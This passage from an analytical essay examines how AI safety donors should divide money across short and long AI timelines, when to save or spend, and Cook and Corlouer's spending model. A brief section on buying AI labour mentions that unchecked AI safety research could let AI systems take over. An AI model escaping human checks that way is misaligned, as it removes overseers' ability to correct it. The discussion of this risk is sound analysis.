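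The ratio of work already done may have moved the other way. In an essay for Forethought, Ord suspects that AI safety professionals already hedge strongly towards early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If they have by now done as much work for early arrival as for late, the growth model gives 0.39 under Kokotajlo's forecast, which clearly favours work for late arrival. One reader of the essay disagreed with Ord, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) if AI came soon. Both could be right, since alignment research for early arrival may be crowded while few people do other work for early arrival.

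### How to split a whole budget

The ratios apply to a little extra money. A large enough gift changes the totals and makes its own later dollars less valuable, and the same logarithmic assumption shows how far a donor should go. Suppose that others will have spent *E* on the early problem and *L* on the late one by the time each is needed. A donor with a budget of *B* gives *x* to the early problem and the rest to the late one. If the work is equally relevant to both, the donor should choose *x* to maximise:

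P(early) × log(*E* + *x*) + P(late) × log(*L* + *B* − *x*)

At the best split, the last dollar does equal good on both sides:

P(early) / (*E* + *x*) = P(late) / (*L* + *B* − *x*)

If the equation would require a negative gift to one side, the donor should give everything to the other.

Suppose the probabilities of early and late arrival are 0.3 and 0.7, and that others will have spent $100 million before early arrival and $1,000 million before late arrival. A donor's first dollar is then worth 0.3/100 if spent on early arrival and 0.7/1,000 if spent on late arrival, so it does 4.3 times as much good on early arrival. A donor with $10 million should give all of it to early arrival, because even the last dollar does 3.9 times as much good there. An extra dollar does equal good on either only when total early spending reaches about $429 million. Since others supply $100 million of that, a donor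 should split only a budget above about $329 million.

A funder with $500 million is past that point. The best split puts 30 per cent of the $1,600 million total, or $480 million, towards early arrival, so the funder gives $380 million to early arrival and $120 million to late arrival. The probabilities determine how everyone's combined money should be divided, and each donor should use their own budget to move the total towards that division.

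Donors can lose substantial value by splitting their budgets in proportion to the probabilities of short and long timelines. The next table shows how much of the best achievable value a donor keeps under some simpler rules.

| Budget | Best split, early to late | Value kept if all goes to early | Value kept if split evenly | Value kept if split 30 to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 to 0 | 100% | 63% | 48% |
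| $500 million | 380 to 120 | 98% | 97% | 88% |
| $1,000 million | 530 to 470 | 88% | 99.9% | 96% |

A small donor who gives 30 per cent to short-timeline work because early arrival has a 30 per cent chance loses more than half the value of the gift. The $500 million funder loses only 3 per cent by splitting its budget evenly, so it would do better to look for excellent grants in both short-timeline and long-timeline work than to refine the percentages.

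The small donor should instead put the whole $10 million into late arrival if others spend more than $429 million on early arrival, rather than $100 million, and the late total stays at $1,000 million. Anthropic's staff have enough wealth to cause a change of that size if much of it goes to work on current models. The calculation assumes that other donors don't change their plans in response.

### Other shapes of returns

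The results of these models depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt warned. Under that assumption, doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar. The value might fall more slowly. In one of the fields Cotton-Barratt simulated in the companion essay, researchers worked on a hundred problems at once, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of only about 1.4. The value could also fall faster, for instance if a few obvious tests find nearly all of a model's flaws.

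| Fall in the next dollar's value when the total doubles | Advantage of early arrival for the first dollar | Budget at which splitting starts | Best split of $500 million, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 1.4 | 1.4 times | $84 million | 148 to 352 |
| Divided by 2 (logarithmic) | 4.3 times | $329 million | 380 to 120 |
| Divided by 4 | 43 times | $555 million | 500 to 0 |

The $10 million donor gives everything to work on early arrival in all three cases. The $500 million funder's best split varies enormously between them, and nobody has measured which case describes AI safety, so the split of $380 million to $120 million is only an illustration. The advice to a small donor is much more reliable, as long as the probabilities and totals stay the same.

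Fixed costs are a bigger problem for that advice. Cotton-Barratt notes that the logarithmic model of returns fails when a task includes a predictable chunk of work that nobody can skip, as in an example from the essay on unknown difficulty. Suppose that a solution for early arrival needs at least $150 million and others will spend only $100 million. A $10 million gift to early work then achieves nothing unless other donors provide the remaining $40 million, so without them it should go to work for late arrival. A $500 million funder could cover the $50 million gap alone. A secure facility for testing dangerous models might have a large fixed cost like this, unlike hiring one more researcher to test a model already in use.

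### Work that helps in both scenarios

So far, each dollar has helped in only one scenario. In a reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that work aimed at short timelines mostly transfers well to longer ones, and better than work aimed at long timelines transfers to short ones. If he is right, the case for early work is stronger at every budget size. Suppose each dollar of early work also does as much for late arrival as 50 cents of late work, while late work does nothing for early arrival. Splitting the budget then becomes worthwhile only above about $1,325 million, instead of $329 million, so the $500 million funder should put everything into early work.

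How much work transfers between scenarios depends largely on how durable it is. A law that takes effect in time for early arrival could count fully in both scenarios. In the example, it would be worth 23 per cent more per dollar than work that helps only under early arrival, if both are equally likely to succeed. To match early-only work, each dollar of a grant designed for late arrival would have to help as much under early arrival as 77 cents of early-only work. Doctoral funding can't do this with a two-year cut-off.

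### Uncertain inputs

A donor who is unsure of the probability of early arrival can use the average of the plausible figures, because the value of a grant increases linearly with that probability. If the donor is unsure how much other people will spend, they need the average of 1/(total spending) rather than the average total, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out. A few scenarios with low spending can dominate that average.

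Suppose the late total is equally likely to be $200 million or $1,800 million. The average is still $1,000 million, but an extra late dollar is worth as much as if the total were certain to be $360 million. The first dollar's advantage from arriving early shrinks from 4.3 times to 1.5 times. If the two possibilities are $100 million and $1,900 million, arriving late is better. A collapse in the value of AI companies could produce the low total by wiping out the wealth of the donors expected to fund later work.

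Spending over the next two years is easier to predict than spending over the next twenty, so this correction usually favours late arrival. The simple argument from neglectedness assumes that plenty of money will be available later, and this is probably its most serious weakness. A donor who doubts that assumption has a reason to fund some long-lag work now, though saving the money for years when funding is scarce may serve the same purpose.

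The inputs may also depend on one another, in which case multiplying their averages can mislead. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of solving the puzzle, about one half, gives $250. Yet an hour spent on the box is worth less than $1, because the big prize comes only with the impossible puzzle.

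Early work could also become less neglected in the cases where it matters. If AI is about to transform the world, visible warning signs will probably attract money and staff in the last year or two. A donor should therefore estimate the total resources for early work by assuming that AI arrives early, not from today's budgets.

### Whether hedging gives a small donor a reason to split

Many donors would still feel uneasy about putting all $10 million on a scenario with a 30 per cent chance. The standard advice is to give everything to the best charity. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this advice from a 1997 article by the economist Steven Landsburg, but makes an exception when the gift is so large, or the charity so small, that diminishing returns set in before all the money is given. The $329 million threshold marks where this exception begins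 to apply.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that risk aversion does not justify splitting donations, because people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose on behalf of others. He allows that there can be other reasons to give to several charities in more realistic settings.

Even a risk-averse donor doesn't clearly have reason to split the budget. With the cost range used earlier, other people's spending gives a one-in-three chance of success if AI arrives early and a two-in-three chance if it arrives late. A donor who mainly fears the worst outcomes should therefore give everything to work for early arrival, where the chance of success is lower. Splitting mostly protects the donor's chance of having personally made a difference.

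Ord told 80,000 Hours about a volcano that might erupt within a year or only after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a late one. A mayor who controls the whole budget should pay for both. But if the town has already paid for most of the earthworks and has no evacuation plan, a resident with a little money to give should put all of it into the plan. Wiblin's summary of the interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), reaches the same conclusion for careers. The safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but individuals don't each need to cover them all.

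The summary also lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as one of the mistakes people make about timelines. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ord used his own next book as an example. If transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting the manuscript, he would feel terrible about the lost years, but the book might still have been the best bet when he started. He said no textbook on rationality recommends making decisions based on whether one might end up feeling like a "chump".

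Fear of regret can also push people the other way, and in 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that it would discourage work on early arrival. If someone spends twenty years on a scenario with a 1 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the chance will usually seem in hindsight to have been almost zero. Fear of regret can therefore discourage either kind of work, depending on which failure people find easier to imagine.

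Ord was right about the feeling of regret, but textbooks do contain a formal decision rule called *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the scenario that actually happens, and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The economist Charles Manski has developed this rule for public policy. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, showed that planners who follow it would split people between treatments in a large class of planning problems, and the rule is still central to his approach in Manski (2025), *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

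For the $10 million donor, minimax regret produces a very uneven split, with about $9 million for early arrival and $1 million for late arrival. Giving everything to late arrival misses a gain of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of success if AI comes early, while giving everything to early arrival misses only 0.14 points if AI comes late. The split minimises the largest possible regret, which is then about 0.13 points either way. Its expected value is about 7 per cent lower than that of giving everything to early arrival.

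The rule protects a donor who has no idea of the probabilities, and it gives up little to do so. It is harder to justify for a donor with even rough forecasts, because it does not use them. It gives the same split of $9 million and $1 million whether the chance of early arrival is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

An equal split also has some theoretical support. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a finance result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that dividing money equally is roughly the best way to protect against the worst case when all the options are highly uncertain to a similar degree. The result doesn't fit this choice well, since the needs of the next two years are much less uncertain than those of the 2040s.

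Learning is a better reason for a small donor to divide some of the money. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, recommends trying many new charities to see which work best, because nobody can reliably predict this in advance. Manski makes a similar case for "adaptive diversification", in which a planner splits people between policies and uses the results to reduce uncertainty over time. For an AI safety donor, this favours small trial grants to work that produces results quickly. A team that tests models can show what it can do within months, in time to affect the donor's next decision, whereas the donor will learn little about a doctoral grant's success for five years.

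## Funding slow-paying work now compared with saving the money

If transformative AI is fifteen years away, a donor can save money today and spend it in five years, when it will have earned interest and the donor will know more about what needs doing. Money meant to prepare for early arrival has to be spent soon. Donors who accept this *asymmetry argument* fund work now that helps if AI arrives early, and save the money meant for late arrival until the early dates have passed.

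### Working hours and money

The argument works best for people's time. Suppose that in 2023 a planner directed the only 500 people who would ever work on AI safety, and thought transformative AI equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If it had not arrived by 2033, all 500 would spend the next ten years preparing for 2043, giving the later date at least 5,000 person-years of work. To give the earlier date as much, the planner would have to assign everyone to it until 2033. Splitting the staff evenly until then would give 2,500 person-years to 2033 and 7,500 to 2043.

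With equal odds and logarithmic returns, giving both dates equal total hours is also the best plan. If the chance of arrival in 2033 were only 30 per cent, the planner should still give that date 60 per cent of the first decade's hours. The best split also depends on the gap between the dates. If the later date were 2038, the earlier one should get 75 per cent of the first decade's hours at equal odds. If the later date were 2053, giving the earlier one all of the first decade's hours would still leave it with half as much work as the later one.

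Donors can save money for later, but the planner can't save staff hours. The planner's staff will be available in the second decade whatever they do in the first, while a donor who spends an entire $10 million fund on work that assumes AI arrives early has nothing left for 2043. Someone who gives away part of each year's salary is in roughly the planner's position, and can use later salaries to fund work for a late arrival. A donor with a fixed fund has to set some of it aside for a late arrival or give up on funding that work.

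Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, applies the asymmetry to strategy as a whole. People who prepare for early arrival and are wrong have time to make a new plan, but people who wrongly prepare for late arrival do not. Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates a bit stronger overall and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, which is about 2033 under Ord's forecast. But Delaney makes an exception for work such as community-building, which takes years of successive effort that nobody can rush at the end. Forethought likewise warned in January 2026 that not all work for long timelines can be "costlessly deferred". The loss from deferring work depends on how long the work takes and when its benefits come.

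### An example with two arrival dates

Suppose transformative AI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in year 5 and a 60 per cent chance of arriving in year 15. A donor has $10 million for work aimed at the later date. The donor can start a programme now, or invest the money at 5 per cent a year and wait until year 5. By then the money will have grown to $12.8 million, and the donor will know whether AI has arrived.

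| Programme | If it starts now | If it starts in year 5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years long; only completion counts | $10 million programme, ready in year 8 | $12.8 million programme, ready in year 13 | Wait |
| 12 years long | Ready in year 12 | Ready in year 17, two years too late | Start now |
| 8 years long; benefits build up every year after completion | 7 years of use | 2 years of use, on a scale 28 per cent larger | Start now |

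The asymmetry argument holds in the first row. If AI arrives in year 15, the donor who waits gets a programme that is 28 per cent larger and still ready in time. If AI arrives in year 5, a programme funded at the start would be unfinished, while the donor who waited would still have the money.

The 12-year programme has to start by year 3 to be ready by year 15, but the donor won't know until year 5 whether it was needed. Anyone who wants such a programme has to pay for it while there is still a 40 per cent chance that AI will arrive first and the money will be wasted.

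The last row damages the argument most, because its programme could wait and still finish on time. Using a $10 million programme for seven years gives 70 million dollar-years, while using a $12.8 million programme for two years gives about 26 million, so starting now is 2.7 times as good. The savings would have to grow by more than 28 per cent a year for waiting to do as well.

Which row applies depends on the work. A secure facility for testing dangerous models is mainly useful once such models exist, so one that opens in year 13 may be almost as useful as one that opens in year 8. Delay matters more for training researchers and building fields, because a trained researcher produces something every year and trains others. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't know what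 the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. If Dafoe's early funders had saved their money for five years, the field would be half its present age. However, Ord chose a successful example, and his list leaves out the fields that never took hold.

Waiting also leaves little room for error. If influence over AI ends two years before it arrives, the real deadline in the late scenario is year 13. An eight-year programme that begins in year 5 would finish exactly then, so a six-month delay in hiring its first director would make it useless.

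AI's arrival date is also uncertain, so a programme that starts five years later has five more years in which AI may arrive before it finishes. Under Ord's forecast, counting from March 2026, an eight-year programme has about a 67 per cent chance of finishing in time if it starts at once, and about 49 per cent if it starts after five years. Even with the extra money from saving, waiting is about 7 per cent worse under this forecast if only finishing in time counts, and 15 to 20 per cent worse under Kokotajlo's. These figures leave out whatever the savings could still buy if AI arrived during the wait. Full spending models, such as the one in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, weigh investment returns each year against the risk of being late.

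### Which work belongs early

Ord discussed the order of work more fully in the 2014 essay that introduced nearsightedness. He thought nearsightedness was a strong reason for delay, and guessed that specific research on a distant risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done early as it would be later. He also described four effects that count against delay.

*Course setting* means finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. The sooner somebody notices, the less training is wasted. *Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, and an earlier gain can be used for more years. *Growth* increases the labour available later, through investment, fundraising or recruitment.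 *Serial depth* is the number of stages that must be done in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

Ord thought growth could be harmful, because a movement that recruits too fast may lose its values or become more likely to collapse. He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business called for a head start of a couple of years at most. This makes serial depth a weaker reason to start research early than the 12-year programme suggests. It may be a stronger reason to start early on work with treaties and universities, which follow their own schedules.

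Ord therefore advised people to begin with movement-building and course setting, then accumulate flexible resources, and leave most specialist technical work until later. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real, or that gives a field enough academic credibility to draw in mainstream researchers. He valued even this research for its effect on later work.

All this assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Ord relied on a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. The median date they gave for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers. Twelve years have passed since then, and forecasts have also shifted to earlier dates. The recruitment rate in the next table comes from Forethought, which estimates the effective altruism community's past growth at 10 to 25 per cent a year.

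| Years until arrival | $1 saved at 5 per cent becomes | A movement growing at 10 to 25 per cent becomes | Years of use from five years' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (Ord's assumption in 2014) | $4.32 | 17 to 800 times as large | 25 |
| 12 (Ord's median now) | $1.80 | 3 to 15 times as large | 7 |
| 4 (Kokotajlo's median, as Ord reports it) | $1.22 | 1.5 to 2.4 times as large | None |

The figure of 800 isn't realistic, since Ord expected recruitment to level off. But with twelve years to go, the advice to invest in people and growth still applies, though less strongly. Most of it no longer applies with four years to go, because a new doctoral student would still be in training and even a fast-growing movement would little more than double. The advice on course setting holds up best, because a funder can reconsider its strategy in a few months.

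Money saved at 5 per cent grows the slowest in every row. But a donor can't assume that a grant will produce the movement's average growth rate, because much of that growth would happen without the donor. A recruitment grant also has to recruit people more cheaply than a later donor could.

Ord's reason for putting off direct research is also weaker when advanced AI is closer. In 2014 researchers had to guess what it would look like, but now they can experiment on systems that may closely resemble it. Direct work is due even under his original schedule. He recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, and more into research on specific risks after that.

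Ord still thinks people undervalue work that takes five years or more to have an effect. His own career is an example. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI (artificial general intelligence) might come too soon. There was time, and many people who now work on the largest risks have told him that the book inspired them to. He then decided it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

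### Buying AI labour later

Saving could bring a bigger gain than investment income if money will soon buy AI systems that can do the work of safety researchers. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion instead of before it. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps tenfold to a hundredfold. By then AI workers could replace human staff, so organisations would no longer have to hire slowly.

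The earlier research note by Forethought explains why this could absorb so much money. A charity that wants a hundred good researchers has to find them, and the hundredth will probably be less able than the first. Once an AI system can do the job, the charity can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford. MacAskill and Davidson suggest using them for biodefence, information security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics.

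AI is already doing some of this kind of work. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation GovAI cites Anthropic's figures on its own internal AI research and development. AI systems completed 26 per cent of that work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A donor who paid for five years of human research at the start of 2026 may have bought some work that a model will soon do for much less.

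AI labour could reverse the last row of the two-date example. If AI cut the eight-year programme to less than about four and a half years for a donor who starts in year 5, waiting would be better, even though the benefits build up yearly. But if AI sped up research in general by that much, the rate of scientific progress would have nearly doubled, and doubling is Ord's threshold for transformative AI. Year 5 would then be close to the arrival date. In the late scenario, waiting is therefore better only if AI speeds up the donor's programme much more than science as a whole. That could happen in interpretability, where much of the work is programming, but it is hard to see it happening in training people or negotiating treaties.

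MacAskill partly shares this worry. He fears that the whole case for saving might fail if large-scale philanthropy depends on learning step by step from real-world experience, a process that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

### What may go wrong with the savings

In August 2026 Manifund, which channels donations to charitable projects, published a reply titled *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5 per cent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund suggests 30 to 50 per cent instead. Manifund has an interest in earlier giving because it distributes donations, and the reply half-jokingly proposes giving $100 million to Manifund's own regranting scheme.

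Its main objection is still a good one. Many of the donors who will compete to fund AI safety later already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with the saver's. In Manifund's illustration, a donor could supply half of all philanthropic funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1 per cent of the total.

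The objection can be added to the earlier model, in which a small donor's dollar did 4.3 times as much good when spent on early arrival as on late arrival. If the donor's savings grow tenfold and nobody else's do, saving for late arrival becomes 2.3 times as good as spending on early arrival. If everybody's money grows tenfold, spending on early arrival is again 4.3 times as good as saving for late arrival. A saver therefore gains only if their savings grow more than other donors' money, and the donors with the most to give already own large stakes in the leading AI companies. Anthropic has also pledged 5 per cent of its shares, on top of its co-founders' pledges, according to the broadcaster KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026).

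AI shares are also a poor way to save for long timelines. Forethought notes that investing in the leading AI companies is most valuable under short timelines, because longer ones leave more room for a slump in AI or for new rivals to overtake today's leaders. In either case, a fund meant for long timelines would shrink in the scenario it was meant for. Chen asked several people who know the field about the chance of an 80 per cent fall within two years. One said that Claude put it at 10 per cent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Another thought that such a fall might not matter much, because funding could be worth far less in that world. Under long timelines, funding seems at least as likely to be worth far more, since a crash would also ruin many of the other donors.

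A donor could avoid much of this risk by diversifying, though some Anthropic employees have told Chen's commenters that a slowdown in AI would weaken the whole economy. Diversifying would also mean giving up the tenfold returns that made saving look attractive.

However the donor invests, the period in which AI labour is both useful and under control may be short. On a 2027 timeline, Forethought expects little time between AI that can do researchers' work and superintelligence. A longer period is more likely if AI arrives later and then improves more slowly, so Forethought considers medium timelines the better target for funders, though not for researchers. Money saved for AI labour is therefore less useful than a donor might hope if AI arrives early.

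People also have to check the safety research that AI systems do. Ajeya Cotra said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that checking everything slows the research down, but that if people stop checking, they may give the AI systems the power to take over. Paying for more copies of an AI system doesn't help unless methods of checking improve first, and researchers have to develop those methods before the donor needs them. Manifund has a similar objection to saving money until AI can run a foundation and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, which looks to Manifund like letting AI take over.

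*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some theoretical support for funding safety research early, even once AI progress has accelerated. It models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on making its AI more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes later stages less dangerous. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, then under the model's main assumptions about timing, the company should do more of the safety research near the start. In one version of the model, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

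These results concern a company under a regulator, and the percentages depend on the assumed starting risk. However, the reasoning about accumulated knowledge also applies fairly well to donors. A donor who waits for the best AI researchers will have less time to use their results, so it may be better to pay for somewhat worse researchers sooner.

### What a donor with $10 million can do

According to the summary of the July episode, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that large donors have trouble spending their money well. Forethought doubts that projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice. A donor with $10 million doesn't have that difficulty, so has less to gain by waiting until AI labour can absorb any sum.

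Part of the dispute also disappears once the donor considers what it will take to spend the saved money later. MacAskill distinguishes ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now on whatever will let donors give more, and faster, at the crucial point. He expects the third will often look best. Manifund replies that the third is much the same as ordinary giving, because a grant today starts an organisation that can use a larger grant later. New organisations take years to work out what to do and earn outsiders' trust, and donors need practice too. If Manifund is right, a donor who expects to spend heavily in 2031 has good reason to fund a few small organisations now.

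The donor in the two-date example can also start the eight-year programme now and save most of the money for it. If the savings earn 5 per cent a year, $10 million covers eight yearly payments of $1.47 million, a total of $11.8 million. The programme is ready in year 8, seven years before the late arrival date, and is 18 per cent larger than if the donor had paid for everything on the first day. Waiting until year 5 to start would have made it 28 per cent larger but left only two years to use it. If AI arrives in year 5, the donor still has about $4.2 million, which they could spend on AI labour if there is time to use it.

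A donor who funds slow-paying work now can redirect the unspent money later only if the grant agreement allows the donor to stop payments. But a doctoral student can't plan around a grant that could end after any news about AI, and a new organisation will struggle to hire on those terms. The donor and the people running the programme should agree in advance which signals would end the payments and release the rest of the money.

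## Computed spending schedules for AI safety funds

The donor in the two-date example could act only at the start and in year 5. A real fund can choose a different amount every year, and each choice affects how much is left for later. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) treated all the money donors had committed to AI safety as a single fund and computed the best amount to spend each year. They concluded that the fund should spend at least 5 per cent of its capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that donors were then spending at most 3 per cent.

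### How the model works

The fund can save its money or spend it on *research* or *influence*. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the control that people worried about AI risk have over AI development, through personal contacts or policy. The model tracks the amounts of money, research and influence, with an equation for how each one changes.

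Money grows through investment returns and new donations:

yearly change in money = growth rate × money − research spending − influence spending

Research grows with spending and slowly goes out of date:

yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

Because of the exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research that year. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $100 million in a single year buys about 4 units of research, while the same sum spread evenly over ten years buys about 20, before any of it fades. Cotton-Barratt's models don't penalize spending in bursts this way, because their logarithmic returns depend only on total spending. The penalty also weakens the simple case for saving, since a fund that spends nothing this year misses this year's cheapest research.

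Influence has a similar equation with two extra terms:

yearly change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × price factor − 0.25 × influence

Existing influence makes new influence cheaper, because people listen more readily to an organisation they already trust. The price factor, which is the amount of influence a dollar buys compared with 2015, has the opposite effect. Cook and Corlouer guessed that it had dropped to 0.6 by 2022 and would eventually reach 0.02, as more groups competed to influence a growing number of AI developers. Without further spending, influence also halves about every 2.8 years, partly because the developers that donors know best may lose their lead.

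The model then combines research and influence into *preparedness*:

preparedness = (0.6 × research^0.3 + 0.4 × influence^0.3)^(1/0.3)

With this formula, a balance of research and influence gives much more preparedness than a lopsided mix. Ten units of each give a preparedness of 10, but 20 units of research with no influence give only 3.6. Cook and Corlouer thought AI safety was mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody could solve in practice without influencing AI developers.

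The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped (logistic) function of preparedness on the day it arrives:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l* × (preparedness − *S*)))

Here *S* is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness raises the chance of success most in the middle of the curve and little near the bottom or top.

Finally, the model multiplies the chance of success at each possible arrival date by the probability of that date and adds up the results. It discounts later dates by 2 per cent a year to allow for other disasters that might make the work useless. The best schedule is the one with the highest total. In each year of that schedule, the last dollar does the same amount of good whether the fund spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. The model can also include last-minute spending after a warning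 that AGI is close, but the main results leave this out.

Cook gave a 90 per cent range for most of the inputs, and many of these ranges are very wide.

| Input | Value in the model | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | 5% to 40% at first, 3% to 15% later |
| Exponent for research spending | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
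| Exponent for influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Fading of research | 3% a year | 1% to 20% a year |
| Time for influence to halve | 2.8 years | 3 months to 4.6 years |
| Discount for other disasters | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% a year |

### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer computed schedules for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The difficulty levels differ in the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 and in the steepness of the curve. The last two columns of this table follow from those two inputs.

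| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | Value of the next unit at that point, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 units | 1.3 times |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 2.8 times |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 6.5 times |

The next table gives the best average annual spending for 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital. The figures in brackets show how much higher the discounted chance of success is than if the fund spent 4 per cent a year indefinitely, half on research and half on influence. The table shows ranges for the hard problem with later medians because the essay's figures for it differ slightly from place to place.

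| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% higher) | 18% (18% higher) | 15% (12% higher) |
| Medium | 30% (39% higher) | 12% (15% higher) | 10% (12% higher) |
| Hard | 35% (12% higher) | 6–8% (6% higher) | 5–9% (2% higher) |

A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is probably close, but slower spending if it is probably far off. This is because a fund facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the success curve, where each extra unit of preparedness achieves little. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the fund has to spend quickly to reach the steep part in time, whereas with a median of 2050 it can let its money grow first. A rich fund also spends a larger share of its capital than a poor one, because the steep part is within its reach.

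The gains are relative, so a 39 per cent increase in the chance of success would take it from, say, 20 per cent to 28 per cent. For a hard problem with a median of 2050, the best schedule barely beats spending 4 per cent a year, so a funder who accepts both assumptions has little reason to worry about timing.

In all nine cases, about half the spending goes to research and half to influence. Influence spending drops more sharply after 2030, probably because of its rising price. The even split depends heavily on how well research can replace influence. If the two are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper and fades more slowly.

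The figure of 35 per cent applies only to someone fairly sure that AGI is close and that the problem is hard. In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all inputs at random from wide ranges, and used it to find simple spending rules that did well on average. The best fixed rule was to spend 4 to 6 per cent a year. The best rule with one change of rate was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but for a funder in 2022 who was unsure of the inputs, it was a better guide than any single cell of the table.

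Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* studies the spending of a whole economy. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending on AI risk averaged slightly more than 8 per cent of GDP, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or nothing could reduce it.

### Bets on late arrival and on early arrival

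Cook and Corlouer found that it is only occasionally best for a funder who expects AGI soon to treat the near term as hopeless and save for the less likely case in which AGI comes late. For this to be the best plan, the chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply past a level of preparedness that the fund can reach within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little.

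In their example, the median is 2030 but the chance of success is only 0.1 per cent if AGI arrives at once. The curve is so flat at the start that an extra unit of preparedness there adds only 1/250 as much to the chance of success as it would at the halfway point. Doubling the chance of success before 2030 would raise it to just 0.2 per cent, so it is better to save for the scenario in which AGI arrives late enough for the fund to get past the flat part. If the fund could never get past it, this reason for waiting would disappear, and a steadier spending rate would be better.

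Spending heavily now can also make sense for a fund that expects AGI around 2050, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. The fund then buys influence while it is still affordable. Much of that influence will have faded by 2050, so the plan gives the best protection if AGI comes early. Cook and Corlouer wanted more people to investigate this bet because it can only be made now.

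Two funders with the same timelines could reasonably make opposite bets if one thought the problem was nearly hopeless at present and the other thought political access was about to become much more expensive.

### Fast-fading and lasting work

In the model, money becomes research or influence in the year the fund spends it, so a doctoral grant counts as soon as the donor pays. In the 2030 case, AGI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, when a student who began a five-year doctorate in 2022 would finish. The model leaves out the risk of finishing too late and is therefore too favourable to work that takes years to produce results.

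It does distinguish between work that fades quickly and work that lasts. Cook and Corlouer's essay includes a second model, in which the community has a stock of *capacity*: money, skilled people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The community can let capacity grow or use it up on direct work, such as applying safety ideas to current AI systems. Direct work fades even faster than influence.

| Time since the spending | Research remaining | Influence remaining | Direct work remaining (second model) |
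|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 78% | 61% |
| 5 years | 86% | 29% | 8% |
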